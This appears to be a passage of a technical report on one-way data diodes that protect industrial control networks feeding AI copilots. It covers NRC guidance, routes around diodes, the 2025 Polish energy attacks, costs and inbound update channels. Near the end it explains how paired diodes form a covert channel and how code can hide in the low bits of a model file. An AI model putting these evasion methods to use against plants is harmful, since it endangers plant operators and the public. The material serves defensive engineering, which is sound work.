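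### What the NRC proposed in June 2026

DG-5103 is part of a much larger package. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, including its reactor security rules, to remove unnecessary burdens. In response, NRC (2026) proposed changes to physical security, cybersecurity, drug testing, working hours and the storage of spent fuel. It accepted comments until 27 July 2026. The existing rules apply until a final version takes effect.

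The NRC argues that making its security rules performance-based would give owners more freedom to choose their measures and suit a wider range of reactors. It estimates that the package will save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. Those figures include everything from drug tests to fuel storage, so they can't be used to tell whether owners would save money by using fewer diodes.

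The advisers' 2021 letter predates the proposal but contains the best argument against moving further in this direction. If the rule only describes a result, a designer can put off choosing hardware until changing it is expensive, and the NRC then has to judge a software boundary that is already built. The existing fleet did adopt diodes under a performance-based rule, as supporters can point out, but those plants had guidance that clearly preferred hardware and had little need for remote control. Developers of remotely operated reactors have a strong commercial reason to choose something else.

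For existing plants, the main pending guidance is DG-5085, the proposed second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) gives the draft's release date as 23 June. DG-5103 uses DG-5085's definition of an attack pathway, which covers physical access, wired and wireless connections, the supply chain and portable devices. Of these, a diode addresses only wired connections.

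The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), an industry research body, plans to publish a framework in early 2027 that could partly or fully replace the programmes that plants built on NEI 08-09 and Regulatory Guide 5.71. The NRC is moving its cybersecurity inspections of operating reactors from every two years to every three, which makes the plants' own checks more important. It says it is also preparing for AI, cloud computing and autonomous operation, among other subjects.

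## What a one-way link does not prevent

A correctly installed data diode guarantees that no data enter the plant through the link it protects, no matter how skilled an intruder on the AI tool's side is or how new the attack method is. Herdes and colleagues similarly value defensive architectures because they can protect against attacks that nobody has yet discovered or disclosed. But the guarantee covers only that link, and a plant usually has many other ways for data, equipment and people to get in.

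*Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Review* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a research letter from the NRC, describes nuclear plants that combine one-way hardware with a ban on wireless technology and other measures. According to the letter, this isolation removes any direct wired route from outside networks. The plants chose their other security controls assuming this isolation was in place, so many devices depend on it. If a contractor adds a modem ten years later, the assumption may fail for all of those devices at once. Plant staff therefore have to analyse the security effects of a change before they make it. The analysis includes data that people carry in by hand, as well as data that arrive by cable or radio.

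### Why the NRC does not accept a diode alone

In its 2022 draft of Regulatory Guide 5.71, the NRC writes that "use of a data diode alone does not provide adequate protection" under its requirement for several layers of defence. It names four routes that attackers can use to get around a diode. At the refinery furnace, they might look like this:

| Route | Example | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
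| Supply chain | A replacement controller arrives with malicious code already in it | Security tests by the supplier and checks on delivery |
| Portable media and devices | A technician connects a laptop that picked up malicious software elsewhere | Laptops that never leave the plant, and scans of anything that comes in |
| Wireless | A supplier installs a controller with a built-in modem | A ban on wireless equipment, or strict limits on what it can connect to |
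| Physical presence | Someone walks up to an unlocked engineering workstation | Locked rooms, passwords and checks on who may enter |

The supply chain is probably the hardest of these for a plant to control. Regulatory Guide 5.96, the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), advises owners to make secure configuration a condition of purchase and to verify it when the equipment arrives. If a supplier refuses to release its source code, the NRC suggests that the supplier run the tests and share the results with confidential details removed. The owner must then rely on the supplier's account of its own product.

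A diode limits malicious code that arrives this way, because the code can't receive new commands through the link, but the code can still do whatever its author programmed in advance.

Portable media may become a bigger problem after a plant installs a diode, because someone then has to carry updates in unless the plant builds a separate inbound channel.

The NRC wants further controls behind the diode so that staff can notice an altered device, limit the effects and restore normal operation before the change does harm. It also recommends removing functions the plant doesn't use and keeping the most critical zones simple, since unusual behaviour is easier to spot in a simple network.

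### Forgotten connections and built-in AI

A diode closes one wired route, but an old cable or modem can leave another open. The NRC's draft advises staff to trace cables, resolve any differences between the drawings and what they find, and examine electrical power, fire suppression and the systems that control temperature in equipment rooms. An attacker who can switch off the cooling in a server room may be able to stop a plant without sending any data to its controllers.

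AI can also enter the control network inside new equipment. According to CISA, some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. Suppliers are adding models that predict changes in grid frequency, for example, and CISA expects more devices with AI functions for engineering and for modifying control. These models run on the plant's side of the diode. If the AI is part of the controller itself, there is no link between the two where a diode could be installed.

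Suppose the refinery buys a furnace controller with an AI function that adjusts the fuel valve. If the function needs replies from the supplier's cloud, the diode blocks them and the function stops working. An engineer might connect the controller to a mobile router to fix this, which would give outsiders a new way in. If the AI model runs entirely inside the controller, it needs no such connection, but it can still make bad adjustments. CISA warns that a model may become less accurate when the production process changes.

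CISA recommends that the purchase contract cover the AI features. The supplier should explain what they do and where the models run. It should also tell the owner if it learns that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The owner should be able to switch AI features off. The plant also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails.

### Three attacks in Poland

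On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at wind and solar farms across Poland and tried to destroy data at a large combined heat and power plant. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes both attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The team later found that the attackers had also hit a smaller heat and power plant that day.

At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators that supervise them, although they kept generating electricity. Each site had a device that served as a firewall and VPN gateway, and people could log in to it from the internet with only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords at several sites. Many of the farms had divided their networks into virtual segments, but this didn't stop the attackers, because they had administrator rights on the device that enforced the separation.

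Replacing the gateway with a diode would have blocked this attack, but it would also have locked out the engineers who maintain these unstaffed sites remotely. If every link had been outbound-only, the grid operators would have had no remote control of the farms even before the attack, which was the main thing the attackers took away. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would have kept remote access and made the break-in harder. It might not have been enough, because some of the gateways had run for long periods with serious software flaws. A farm that used a diode only to feed an AI tool would still have had the vulnerable gateway next to it.

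The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm. From there, the attackers reached a private mobile network that a grid operator uses to exchange data with energy sites. The operator had tried to prevent such problems by requiring a simple serial line for all communication with the farm's control unit, and the farm complied. But nobody had set rules for the mobile router's administration port, which was on a network behind the firewall that the attackers controlled.

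On the mobile network, the attackers found a controller with a built-in modem at the heat and power plant. It still had its factory password, and the network's settings let any device contact any other. The controller was also connected to the plant's supervisory system and to other controllers. After exploring the plant's network for about a week, the attackers stopped three controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators recovered quickly enough that customers didn't lose heat or electricity.

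The plant's main firewall withstood the attack. The attackers entered by the other route, then tried and failed to log in to the firewall from inside the plant. A diode in its place would almost certainly not have changed the outcome.

A diode on the mobile link could have prevented the attack if the controller only needed to send readings to the grid operator. If the operator also sends commands over that link, the diode would have blocked those too. CERT Polska recommends limiting traffic between the plant and the mobile network to what a defined purpose requires, stopping devices on that network from contacting each other, and changing factory passwords. These measures work whether or not the operator sends commands. A company that can't check how the mobile network is set up should trust it no more than the internet.

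One-way export could also have helped the investigators. When the operators reset the stopped controllers, they erased the logs on them, and the attackers wrecked the controller they had come in through. If a plant continually sends its logs out through a diode, an intruder in the control network can't reach the copies through that link. However, the replication software must not copy deletions.

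At the large plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, signs of an intrusion went back to March 2025. Intruders stole passwords and sensitive operational information, and they were particularly interested in computers with "scada" in their names. In December, the attackers tried to wipe data across the company's internal network, but detection software on the computers blocked them. A diode at the edge of the control network wouldn't have protected the office computers or the information on them, but it might have kept the attackers away from the control equipment if there was no other connection.

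### Secrecy of the exported data

The theft of information at the large plant shows that some attackers want to read data rather than send commands. A one-way outbound link does not stop an intruder on the receiving side from reading exported data.

CISA advises companies to prioritize protecting engineering documents, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams, because they stay useful to attackers for a long time. The same documents help a copilot interpret tag names. An equipment list from a plant like the smaller one in Poland could show an attacker which controller has a modem, so exporting the list to an AI tool could make an attack by another route easier.

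Individual measurements usually lose their value sooner, but they show what a plant is doing. Anyone who can read the oil flow through the refinery furnace can tell which day production fell. If a supplier uses the readings to train a model, the model may retain some of that information much longer than the plant intended.

The plant can reveal less by exporting hourly averages, but an hourly average would also have hidden the 70 seconds of low pressure that explained why pump P-101 tripped. Encrypting the data on the receiving side and logging every query to the replica are easier choices because they don't make the copilot less useful. The company can also agree with the supplier on where to store the data and whether the supplier may train models on it. CISA cautions that a foreign supplier may have to follow its own government's orders, even against the customer's interests.

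### False measurements pass through too

A gateway checks whether a number arrives intact, but not whether it is true. Suppose the temperature sensor on pump P-101's bearing gets stuck at 61 °C while the bearing heats up to 95 °C:

1. The plant-side proxy reads 61 and adds a checksum.
2. The proxy on the other side confirms that the number hasn't changed on the way.
3. The replica stores 61 and marks it as good.
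4. The copilot reports that the bearing is healthy.

Lee and colleagues point out that security measures can block harmful acts but don't address ordinary wear in a system.

The control room also shows 61 °C, so comparing its screens with the copilot's answer shows no discrepancy. The comparison does work if an intruder changes only the exported value, because the control room still has the correct one. It also works if the intruder alters the replica or the copilot's computer, which the diode does not protect because both are outside the plant.

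CISA suggests training staff to check an AI tool's output against other instruments or their own senses. For the bearing, they could check a vibration reading or listen to the pump. False readings can also get into a model's training data, and the model may then stay wrong after someone has replaced the sensor. If a person acts on the resulting wrong advice, the error affects the plant even though the link is one-way.

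### How much diodes reduce incidents

A measured figure for how many incidents diodes prevent is hard to find. The closest comes from Owl Cyber Defense (2019), a company that sells diodes. It quotes the US Department of Homeland Security as concluding that seven defensive strategies would have prevented 98% of the industrial incidents that the department's response team handled in 2014 and 2015.

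The 98% figure is for all the strategies combined, which include data diodes, lists of approved software, better management of logins, and secure remote access. If the other measures would have stopped 97 of every 100 incidents on their own, diodes added only one, but if the others would have stopped 50, diodes added 48. The figure is consistent with either case, so a salesperson can't use it as the success rate of a diode.

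The experience of US nuclear plants doesn't show how much one-way hardware improves security either. Sampson calls hardware separation "a proven approach" for existing reactors but gives no incident figures. All operating US reactors have committed to one-way hardware, so researchers can't compare them with similar reactors without it. Reactors also have guards, locked cabinets and strict rules for portable devices, which makes it hard to isolate the diode's effect.

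A study of ordinary plants would need to be very large. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 plants with diodes and 1,000 without, each year 1 in 200 plants without a diode has a serious incident, and a diode halves this risk.

- Expected incidents in one year: 5 without diodes and 2.5 with them, a difference of 2.5
- Typical chance variation in that difference: √(5 + 2.5), or about 2.7
- Expected incidents in ten years: 50 and 25, a difference of 25
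- Typical chance variation over ten years: √(50 + 25), or about 8.7

After one year, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from chance. They would need about ten years of data for a reasonably clear answer, and even then the result could be misleading, because companies that buy diodes may also spend more on other protection.

For now, the case for diodes rests mainly on engineering. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance bases its confidence on the laws of physics, which are a very good reason to believe that packets can't come back through the link. But how many incidents a diode prevents depends on how attackers would otherwise get in, and that can't be derived from physics. Analyses of real attacks are more useful here. The Polish cases include one attack that a diode would have blocked and one that would have gone around it.

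Better statistics would also require companies to recognise attacks when they happen. The smaller Polish plant was under maintenance at the time, and the company first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. The company reported the shutdown for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks that day. CERT Polska now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents.

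## What one-way designs cost to build and run

A data diode costs from less than $5,000 to more than $100,000 per connection. Over ten years, the hardware may be the smaller part of the total cost, because the plant also pays for servers, software and skilled staff, and loses every function that depends on sending something back into the control network. The number of incidents that a diode prevents is harder to measure than its price.

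### Published prices

Few vendors publish prices. The Hague Security Delta's *Understanding the Strategic and Technical Significance of Technology for Security* (2021) gives Owl Cyber Defense's estimate of €30,000 to €150,000 per diode, taken from a 2012 magazine article. Fox-IT, a Dutch manufacturer, told the study's researchers that the cheapest certified configuration costs €15,000.

Resellers' prices fall inside that range. Digital Marketplace's *Forecpoint / Everfox Data Diodes*, a listing in the UK government's purchasing catalogue, prices a diode at £34,368 a unit. In the US, CDW-G's *Forcepoint Data Diode Security Appliance* lists one appliance at $82,293.74. CDW discontinued that item in May 2025, so the price is only a rough guide to what a buyer would pay now.

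Certification adds to the expense because formally verifying a design is slow and costly. According to The Hague Security Delta, most owners of critical infrastructure accept EAL4, so a plant that requires EAL7 may be paying for more assurance than similar companies ask for. The market is also small, with only about 15 vendors worldwide when the study appeared.

### The costs around the diode

The Everfox listing specifies two rack servers, one on each side of the diode, each with mirrored drives and two power supplies. The supplier suggests using load balancers with several diodes to keep data flowing if one fails. This would require at least two diodes and probably four servers, roughly doubling the hardware cost.

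Each protocol also needs a software connector, and vendors charge for software in different ways. Fend's *Cybersecurity Challenges in Critical Facilities*, from a US maker of small diodes, says that the purchase price includes every supported protocol. OPSWAT (2021) offered higher speeds on one of its gateways as a licence upgrade and also rented out the hardware. A buyer should therefore ask for one quote that covers the historian, OPC UA and alarms at the speed the plant needs.

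Nexor's *So, you want to buy a diode* warns that custom connector scripts cost little at first but need a lot of maintenance and in-house expertise. Nexor sells the alternative, but the warning is fair for a plant where only one engineer understands the scripts.

Staff have to test every data flow before they rely on it, as Niedermaier recommends in *Data Diodes* (2026). They should repeat at least some of the tests whenever someone upgrades the historian or adds a protocol.

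Estimates of installation work differ widely. The Hague Security Delta says installation can take up to two days and requires skills that many customers lack. OPSWAT, which now sells Fend's diodes, says ordinary maintenance staff install most of them in under an hour. Both may be right, since reading a few controllers is a much smaller job than copying a refinery's historian.

Faults take longer to find because the sender can't tell whether its data arrived. If the copilot's newest furnace reading is twenty minutes old, an engineer with a two-way link could query the plant's historian from the replica and see where the replies stop. With a diode, one person has to check the plant-side proxy while another checks the receiving side, and they compare packet numbers over the phone. This may take ten minutes if both computers are in the same building, but it takes longer at an unstaffed pumping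 station because someone first has to drive there.

### The US defence trial of low-cost diodes

The lowest commercial price comes from a trial by the Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP), which tests energy and environmental technology for the US Department of Defense. The department's managers want performance data from the equipment in its roughly 300,000 buildings, utilities and other facilities. SERDP-ESTCP's *2021 ESTCP Project of the Year Award for Installation Energy and Water* reports that earlier diodes often cost more than $100,000 per connection, which is hard to justify for a boiler or an air conditioner.

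In August 2019, ESTCP began a project with Fend, whose diode was meant to cost a twentieth as much. Tetreault and Chipley (2021), in *OSD's Energy Technology Demonstration Program*, put the target at less than $5,000 a unit. The device needs no separate servers because its own processors read data from the equipment on one side and forward it to a local network or cloud service on the other.

Dunn and Patel's *Physical Cybersecurity* (2021) describes three sets of tests. BACnet and LonTalk, in the table below, are protocols for building equipment, and FTP is one for transferring files.

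| Test | Site | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | An Army Corps of Engineers laboratory in Champaign, Illinois | Sent data over Modbus, BACnet, LonTalk and FTP | All four worked |
| Long-term use | Occupied buildings at the same laboratory | Collected data from running building systems | The diodes operated continuously |
| Attack | An Army team at Redstone Arsenal and a Navy test centre at Port Hueneme | Tried to send data backwards and to disrupt or disable the diode | The attacks failed |

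The attack tests are the most credible results because two military teams did them, whereas Fend's own staff helped run the project. The tests also partly address a complaint in the Dutch study that some security professionals distrust cheap diodes. The long-term results are less useful to a plant operator because Dunn and Patel don't report a rate of data loss.

OPSWAT's *Data Diodes* summarises the trial's cost comparison.

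| Alternative to a diode | Cost of the alternative | Time for the diode to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying disks or drives by hand | $2,100–10,000 a year | 0.5–2.4 years |
| New industrial firewall | $3,000, then $600–2,000 a year | 1–4 years |
| Firewall the site already owns | $600–2,000 a year | 2.5–8.3 years |
| Separate network for the equipment | $5,000–12,500 per facility, plus any fibre between sites | Immediate |
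| A wire for each signal | $30,000–50,000 for a typical installation | Immediate |

The figures for an existing firewall show how the calculation works. A diode that costs $5,000 and saves $2,000 a year pays for itself in 2.5 years, and one that saves $600 a year takes 8.3 years. This only holds if the diode has no running costs. If it needed just $500 of staff time a year, the slower payback would become:

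- $5,000 ÷ ($600 − $500) = 50 years

A site with a cheap, well-run firewall therefore has little financial reason to replace it. The financial case for replacing hand-carried disks is much stronger. Burning one DVD a day takes about five minutes, which at $72 an hour comes to $2,190 a year. At some military sites, contractors who guarantee energy savings send engineers to collect the performance data on hard drives. According to SERDP-ESTCP, those data can be six months old when someone sees them, and a diode could provide a continuous stream for less than the cost of one business trip. A $5,000 diode would cost less than an expensive international trip but more than a drive across the state.

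Fend's *ESTCP Data Diode Evaluation Project* (2022) reports that installing its diode cost at least 90% less than installing older ones. The diode paid off for jobs that need only a stream of readings, such as checking the condition of equipment. SERDP-ESTCP expects such streams to make cloud-based predictive analytics and machine learning possible at sites that previously had no outside connection.

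The trial also found that some equipment needs an extra converter to put its data in a supported format, and that some projects need more bandwidth than these small devices have. Such a diode would suit an AI tool that predicts chiller failures from a few dozen readings, but a copilot that searches a refinery's entire historian would probably need one of the larger gateways.

### Functions the plant loses

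An outbound diode rules out on-demand readings and remote support from suppliers. Plant staff can describe a fault by phone and send exported readings, but some repairs will require a visit that a remote session would have avoided.

A diode also blocks active asset scanning from outside the control network. A scanner sends a request to every address on a network and builds an inventory from the replies, often with each device's model and software version. A company's central security team may use one scanner for twenty plants. With a diode at each plant, every site needs its own scanner inside the control network, or software that only listens to traffic. Listening is less likely to disrupt old controllers, but it can miss a device that rarely transmits.

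The most valuable function lost with a one-way design may be automatic optimisation, in which software calculates better set points and writes them to the controllers. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October 2025 that it had put several AI agents in direct control of equipment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents run a unit that uses liquid amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, checked their reliability, and connected them to the plant's existing control system.

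Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity. The two companies were still evaluating the system, and both benefit from favorable results. The figures are broadly in line with other industries. McKinsey's *Artificial intelligence helps cut emissions and costs in cement plants* describes a cement plant where AI in autonomous mode improved throughput and energy efficiency by up to 10%.

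A plant with a diode can still make these savings if the optimiser runs inside the control network, as software tied into the plant's own control system can. Its commands then never cross the boundary. The diode blocks them only when the optimiser runs outside, for example in a supplier's cloud.

Even then, people can act on the software's advice. McKinsey's *An AI power play* describes software at the US power company Vistra that gives operators a recommendation every 30 minutes for burning less fuel per unit of electricity. Imubit, which sells optimisation software, argues that a controller writing set points maintains the savings continuously because it responds faster than an operator can. This is plausible for a process that changes every minute, but less so for a power station whose operators get new advice twice an hour. The diode therefore costs a plant the difference between what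 it would save with automatic control and what it saves when operators follow advice, and good measurements of that difference are hard to find.

Much of the value in plant data can be gained without a return path. McKinsey's *Unlocking the value of digital operations in electric-power generation* describes an analysis of a gas-fired power station that used a year of readings from 1,600 variables, taken every five seconds, to look for what made fuel use vary. A plant would have to export only 320 values a second to supply that data.

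### Costs the plant avoids

Detroit's water department is the best-known example of savings on firewalls. It had paid a communications company to manage the pair of firewalls between its operations and business networks. After a risk assessment in early 2011, it replaced them with a unidirectional gateway that copies a PI historian. Waterfall Security, which sold the gateway, says in *Cybersecurity For Detroit Water* that this saved $10,000 a month in firewall management. Saparia and Ginter (2012) report that the change paid for itself within the year. If firewall management was the only saving, the gateway can't have cost much more than $120,000, which fits the usual price of large diodes at the time.

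Detroit saved $120,000 a year, which is 60 to 200 times the $600 to $2,000 that OPSWAT gives for maintaining one industrial firewall. The department served about 40% of Michigan's population and had outsourced the work, so its bill is a poor guide to what a single factory would spend.

Waterfall Security also gives an estimate of $7 million a year in electricity savings from software that uses the replica to plan how to run Detroit's pumps. This is strong evidence that a program can be worth a lot without write access. But the software could have read the same data through a firewall, so the $7 million can't be credited to the one-way hardware.

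Plants that still collect data by hand can save the labour and travel described above. Power companies may also avoid some compliance work under the grid rules if none of their other links is two-way.

### Ten years at the refinery furnace

Suppose the refinery wants to export furnace data to a copilot on its business network and has to choose between a firewall and a unidirectional gateway. The comparison leaves out the replica and the copilot, which both designs need. It also leaves out installation, which would add only about $2,300 for two people working two days at $72 an hour. It assumes that all prices stay the same for ten years.

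| Ten-year cost | Firewall | Gateway | Where the inputs come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $10,000 | $100,000 | Sourced: $5,000 per firewall and $100,000 per gateway. Assumed: a new firewall after five years |
| Two servers, replaced once | – | $20,000 | Sourced: the number of servers. Assumed: $5,000 each |
| Updates, licences and vendor support | $20,000 | $50,000 | Sourced: $2,000 a year for the firewall. Assumed: $5,000 a year for the gateway |
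| Staff time | $72,000 | $28,800 | Sourced: $72 an hour. Assumed: 100 hours a year for firewall rules and alarms, 40 for faults and backfill on the gateway |
| Supplier visits in place of remote support | – | $100,000 | Sourced: $5,000 for a long trip. Assumed: two a year |
| **Total** | **$102,000** | **$298,800** | |

The gateway costs $196,800 more, or almost $20,000 a year. Half of the difference comes from supplier visits, so the refinery should check how often its suppliers log in before it compares hardware prices.

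Suppose a supplier also offers a cloud program that could adjust the furnace automatically. If the furnace burns $4 million of fuel a year (assumed) and the program saves 5%, the refinery saves $200,000 a year. The 5% is the smallest of the Fadhili figures, although that figure was for electricity. With the gateway, operators have to enter the program's advice by hand. If this loses a fifth of the saving (assumed), the refinery gives up $40,000 a year, or $400,000 over ten years.

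Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the comparison | Gateway compared with firewall over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | $196,800 more |
| The furnace never needs remote support | $96,800 more |
| A $5,000 diode is enough, with no servers or vendor support | $31,800 more |
| Firewall upkeep costs as much as in Detroit | $911,200 less |
| The cloud program loses a fifth of its savings | $596,800 more |
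| The cloud program loses all of its savings | $2,196,800 more |

The result depends most on how much the refinery would gain by letting a program outside the control network write set points. If the gateway reduces the program's savings by about 15% or more, that loss exceeds the gateway's entire ten-year cost. If the refinery only wants a copilot that answers questions, it loses no savings, and the result depends on firewall upkeep and supplier visits. To get the extra savings from automatic control, the refinery would have to open the return path that the gateway was meant to remove.

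These totals exclude the harm from an attack. If a false command could cause a fire and a long shutdown costing $50 million (assumed), the original extra cost of almost $20,000 a year is worth paying if the gateway lowers the yearly chance of such an event by at least 1 in 2,500. On the bottling line, where a wrong command might ruin a shift's product worth $100,000 (assumed), the same gateway would have to prevent one such loss about every five years to justify its cost.

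## Ways to send updates and decisions back into the plant

An optimiser inside the control network can adjust the refinery furnace automatically without taking commands from outside, but its model goes out of date as the refinery buys different crude oils and deposits build up in the furnace's pipes. A model that calculated good set points in March may waste fuel in June. If the supplier retrains the model, a 200-megabyte file, every week on data from the replica historian, staff have to get each new version into a plant whose only link is an outbound diode. Security patches, recipes and production schedules have to get in too.

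### What the NRC asks of an update

In its 2022 draft of Regulatory Guide 5.71, the NRC accepts necessary updates to a device behind a diode if the plant uses several different security measures to ensure that the update contains no known malware and arrives unaltered. In the NRC's view, such an update does not circumvent the diode's protection of wired connections.

A malware scan addresses the first condition, although a scanner built to recognise malicious programs can detect little in a file of 50 million numbers. Choosing a file format that can hold only numbers helps, because some popular formats for AI models, such as Python's pickle, can also hold code that runs when a program opens the file.

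For the second condition, an engineer can use a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different hash. The engineer calculates the hash of the file that arrived and compares it with the supplier's.

A file can meet both of the NRC's conditions and still be a bad model. If an intruder changed readings on the replica before the supplier used them for training, the scan would find nothing and the hashes would match. The refinery therefore needs its own test, which for an AI model matters at least as much as those two conditions. It could run the new model on last month's readings and compare its set points with the current model's. If they differ by more than a few degrees, somebody should find out why before installing the new model.

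A nuclear plant might also have trouble showing that weekly retraining is necessary. The refinery could also consider whether it needs weekly retraining, since monthly updates would cut the number of files from 52 a year to 12.

### Carrying the file in on a disc

DHS's *Recommended Practice* (2018), from the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how to carry antivirus updates into a control system by hand. The same steps work for the Monday model:

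1. An engineer checks that the download really comes from the supplier and saves it on a computer reserved for this job.
2. The engineer scans the file and compares its hash with the supplier's.
3. The engineer writes the file to a new, blank CD and locks the disc so that nobody can add to it.
4. Staff load the model on a test system that closely resembles the real one and look for side effects.
5. They scan the disc again, in case the test system has put something on it.
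6. They install the model on a less critical machine, such as a backup server, and then on the main one.
7. They watch the plant for unusual behaviour.

DHS considers this more work than automatic updating but "not prohibitively time-consuming". A reasonable guess for the refinery is two hours a week, or 104 hours a year.

The checks in steps 1 and 2 are there because attackers have broken into update servers and replaced updates with malware. In 2014, according to DHS, a Chinese company put malware on handheld scanners and in their updates. Many automatic updates have only a cyclic redundancy check, which detects accidental damage, but an attacker can recalculate it after changing the file. A cryptographic hash is much stronger, but if the supplier publishes it on the same website as the file, an intruder can replace both. The refinery can avoid this by phoning the supplier on a number it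 already has and asking someone to read out the hash, which is 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 format.

A USB drive is riskier than a CD because people take it back out of the plant and reuse it. A malicious program in the plant could copy stolen data onto the drive and collect new instructions from it when it returns. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) recommends scanning media before and after use, and reformatting them before using them on different equipment. It also advises plants to buy their own drives, label them with their purpose, lock them away and set up an alert for every insertion. A write-once CD makes much of this unnecessary, and Waterfall Security says some sites with its gateways use them. If the plant destroys the disc afterwards, no data can leave on it.

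Whether carrying files in by hand is practical may depend on how often staff need to do it. *Unidirectional Security in SCADA*, a practitioner's blog post, compares a USB drive with an inbound gateway. For quarterly patches, it favours the drive, because a gateway would leave an inbound route open all year for four short transfers. The case for a gateway is better for daily antivirus signatures, since staff are unlikely to carry a drive in reliably every day and each trip is another chance of infection. If a plant could use only one method, the post favours the drive, with strict controls and signature updates cut to once a week. A weekly update to an AI model would fit into that routine.

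Every file sent through a gateway is also another chance for a malicious file to get in, so the point about repeated trips is only partly right. The gateway removes the risks of the drive itself and of careless handling, but not the risk in the file.

### A second diode pointing inward

With an inbound diode, the supplier's file can arrive a few minutes after training ends. A computer outside the plant checks the file, the diode carries it in, and a computer on the plant side stores it for installation.

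This inbound diode uses the same hardware as the outbound one, but it does not protect the furnace from commands, so the checks alone determine what enters the plant. The diode guarantees that nothing leaves through that link, which is what defence agencies wanted when they developed diodes.

Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Software Update Solution* describes a product that checks each file's type, scans it for malware and lets it in only if its hash is on a list. The hash list is a strong check for the model file as long as somebody at the refinery confirms the new hash by phone every Monday and then adds it. If the supplier's computer can edit the list, an intruder on that computer can approve any file.

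A digital signature would make the weekly phone call unnecessary. The supplier signs each model with a secret key, and the plant checks the signature with a matching public key that it installed once. The refinery would then depend on the supplier to protect the secret key all year. Everfox offers tools that automatically import Windows updates into an isolated network every day and check signatures several times during the process. Daily imports therefore need little staff time once the system works.

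Australia's government security rules (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) require staff who import data by hand to quarantine anything that fails a check until someone has reviewed it. The same rule would be sensible for an automatic gateway, because busy staff might otherwise be tempted to switch off the check.

Attackers can target the checking software itself. The software has to open and interpret a file to inspect it, and a carefully malformed file can exploit a flaw in the software and take over the computer. If that computer is on the plant's side of the diode, the attacker is then inside the plant's network. NCSC therefore doesn't accept an inbound diode followed by software checks as a "Cross Domain" solution, its term for a set of controls that manages the risk of moving data between networks with different levels of trust. At a minimum, it expects hardware to verify the structure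 of untrusted data.

Isode's *Data Diodes and Semantic Checking at Secure Boundaries*, a white paper from a company that sells message-checking software, describes an existing import diode that accepts only data in one simple format. A program outside the protected network converts each file to that format, and a programmable chip checks the result. The chip checks only the structure, so it could confirm that an AI model file contains 50 million numbers but not that they make a good model.

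Buyers should also ask which version of the NCSC guidance a product follows. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, NCSC is phasing out its original design patterns for importing and exporting data. The new guidance treats the checks as a pipeline that builds confidence in the data step by step. It is meant for organisations that expect a targeted attack with serious consequences, which would include some refinery operators but few bottling companies.

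### How two diodes form a two-way channel

Each diode carries data in only one direction, but an attacker can use an outbound and an inbound diode together to hold a conversation with a malicious program inside the plant:

1. The program enters the control network, hidden in an update.
2. It makes a list of the controllers and hides the list in the readings that the outbound diode exports.
3. The attacker reads the list on the replica and writes instructions for one of the controllers.
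4. The attacker hides those instructions in the next file, and the inbound diode carries them in.
5. The program carries out the instructions and exports the result.

Without an inbound route, the attacker cannot get past step 3. The weekly CD also completes this loop, but the attacker has to wait until Monday for each new move. A permanently open inbound diode could reduce that wait to seconds.

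Some vendors sell this two-way property as a feature. OPSWAT offers a pair of diodes pointing in opposite directions for systems that need "secure command-response behavior". Owl Cyber Defense sells a unit with two separate one-way paths and lists remote command and control among its uses. Only the more protected side can start a transfer, but the reply may still contain a command, as with a firewall's outbound-only rule. NCSC uses the term "anti-pattern", meaning a design to avoid, for a diode in each direction with software on the trusted side that processes the content and manages the exchange.

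Separating the directions makes messages easier to check. Isode points out that a device can check each message in a one-way flow by itself, while rules for a two-way protocol have to account for timing and order. The plant can also check outbound messages for leaked secrets and inbound messages for malware. Whether a pair of diodes is much safer than a firewall depends on how tightly the plant limits inbound messages.

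The refinery's gateway could first check the format, accepting only files with exactly 50 million numbers, each within a stated range. NCSC recommends such "known good" checks, and says they should also decode any data packed inside a field and check the contents. An ordinary program would fail the format check, but an attacker could still hide one in the last binary digit of each number, with almost no effect on the model's answers. Those digits hold 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes, which is enough for a sizeable program. Rounding every number after the hash check would erase those digits, though a determined attacker could use others.

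Limiting how often files can enter the plant slows an attacker's exchange with systems inside. At one file a week, the attacker has 52 chances a year to send something in. Delivering each file at a fixed time also stops the attacker from signaling through its arrival time.

The tightest limit is on what messages can contain. If the refinery sends in only one set point a day, and the gateway accepts only whole degrees from 360 °C to 375 °C, each message is one of 16 values and carries 4 bits. The five-byte Modbus request from earlier in this report has 40 bits, so smuggling it in would take ten days, whereas a 1.6-billion-bit model file could carry it in a fraction of a second. The plant could limit recipes the same way by storing eight inside and letting the gateway pass only a number from 1 to 8. Isode gives a similar example from military radio, where allowing only a few message types and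 limiting how often they are sent can together prevent a hidden channel.

However, the attacker may be able to do harm using only permitted messages. Someone who always chooses 375 °C may waste a lot of fuel, so the refinery must be able to tolerate every value on the list. Inbound diodes are much easier to justify for schedules and recipes than for models, because a model update can't fit in a few bits.

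### Switches that open for a limited time

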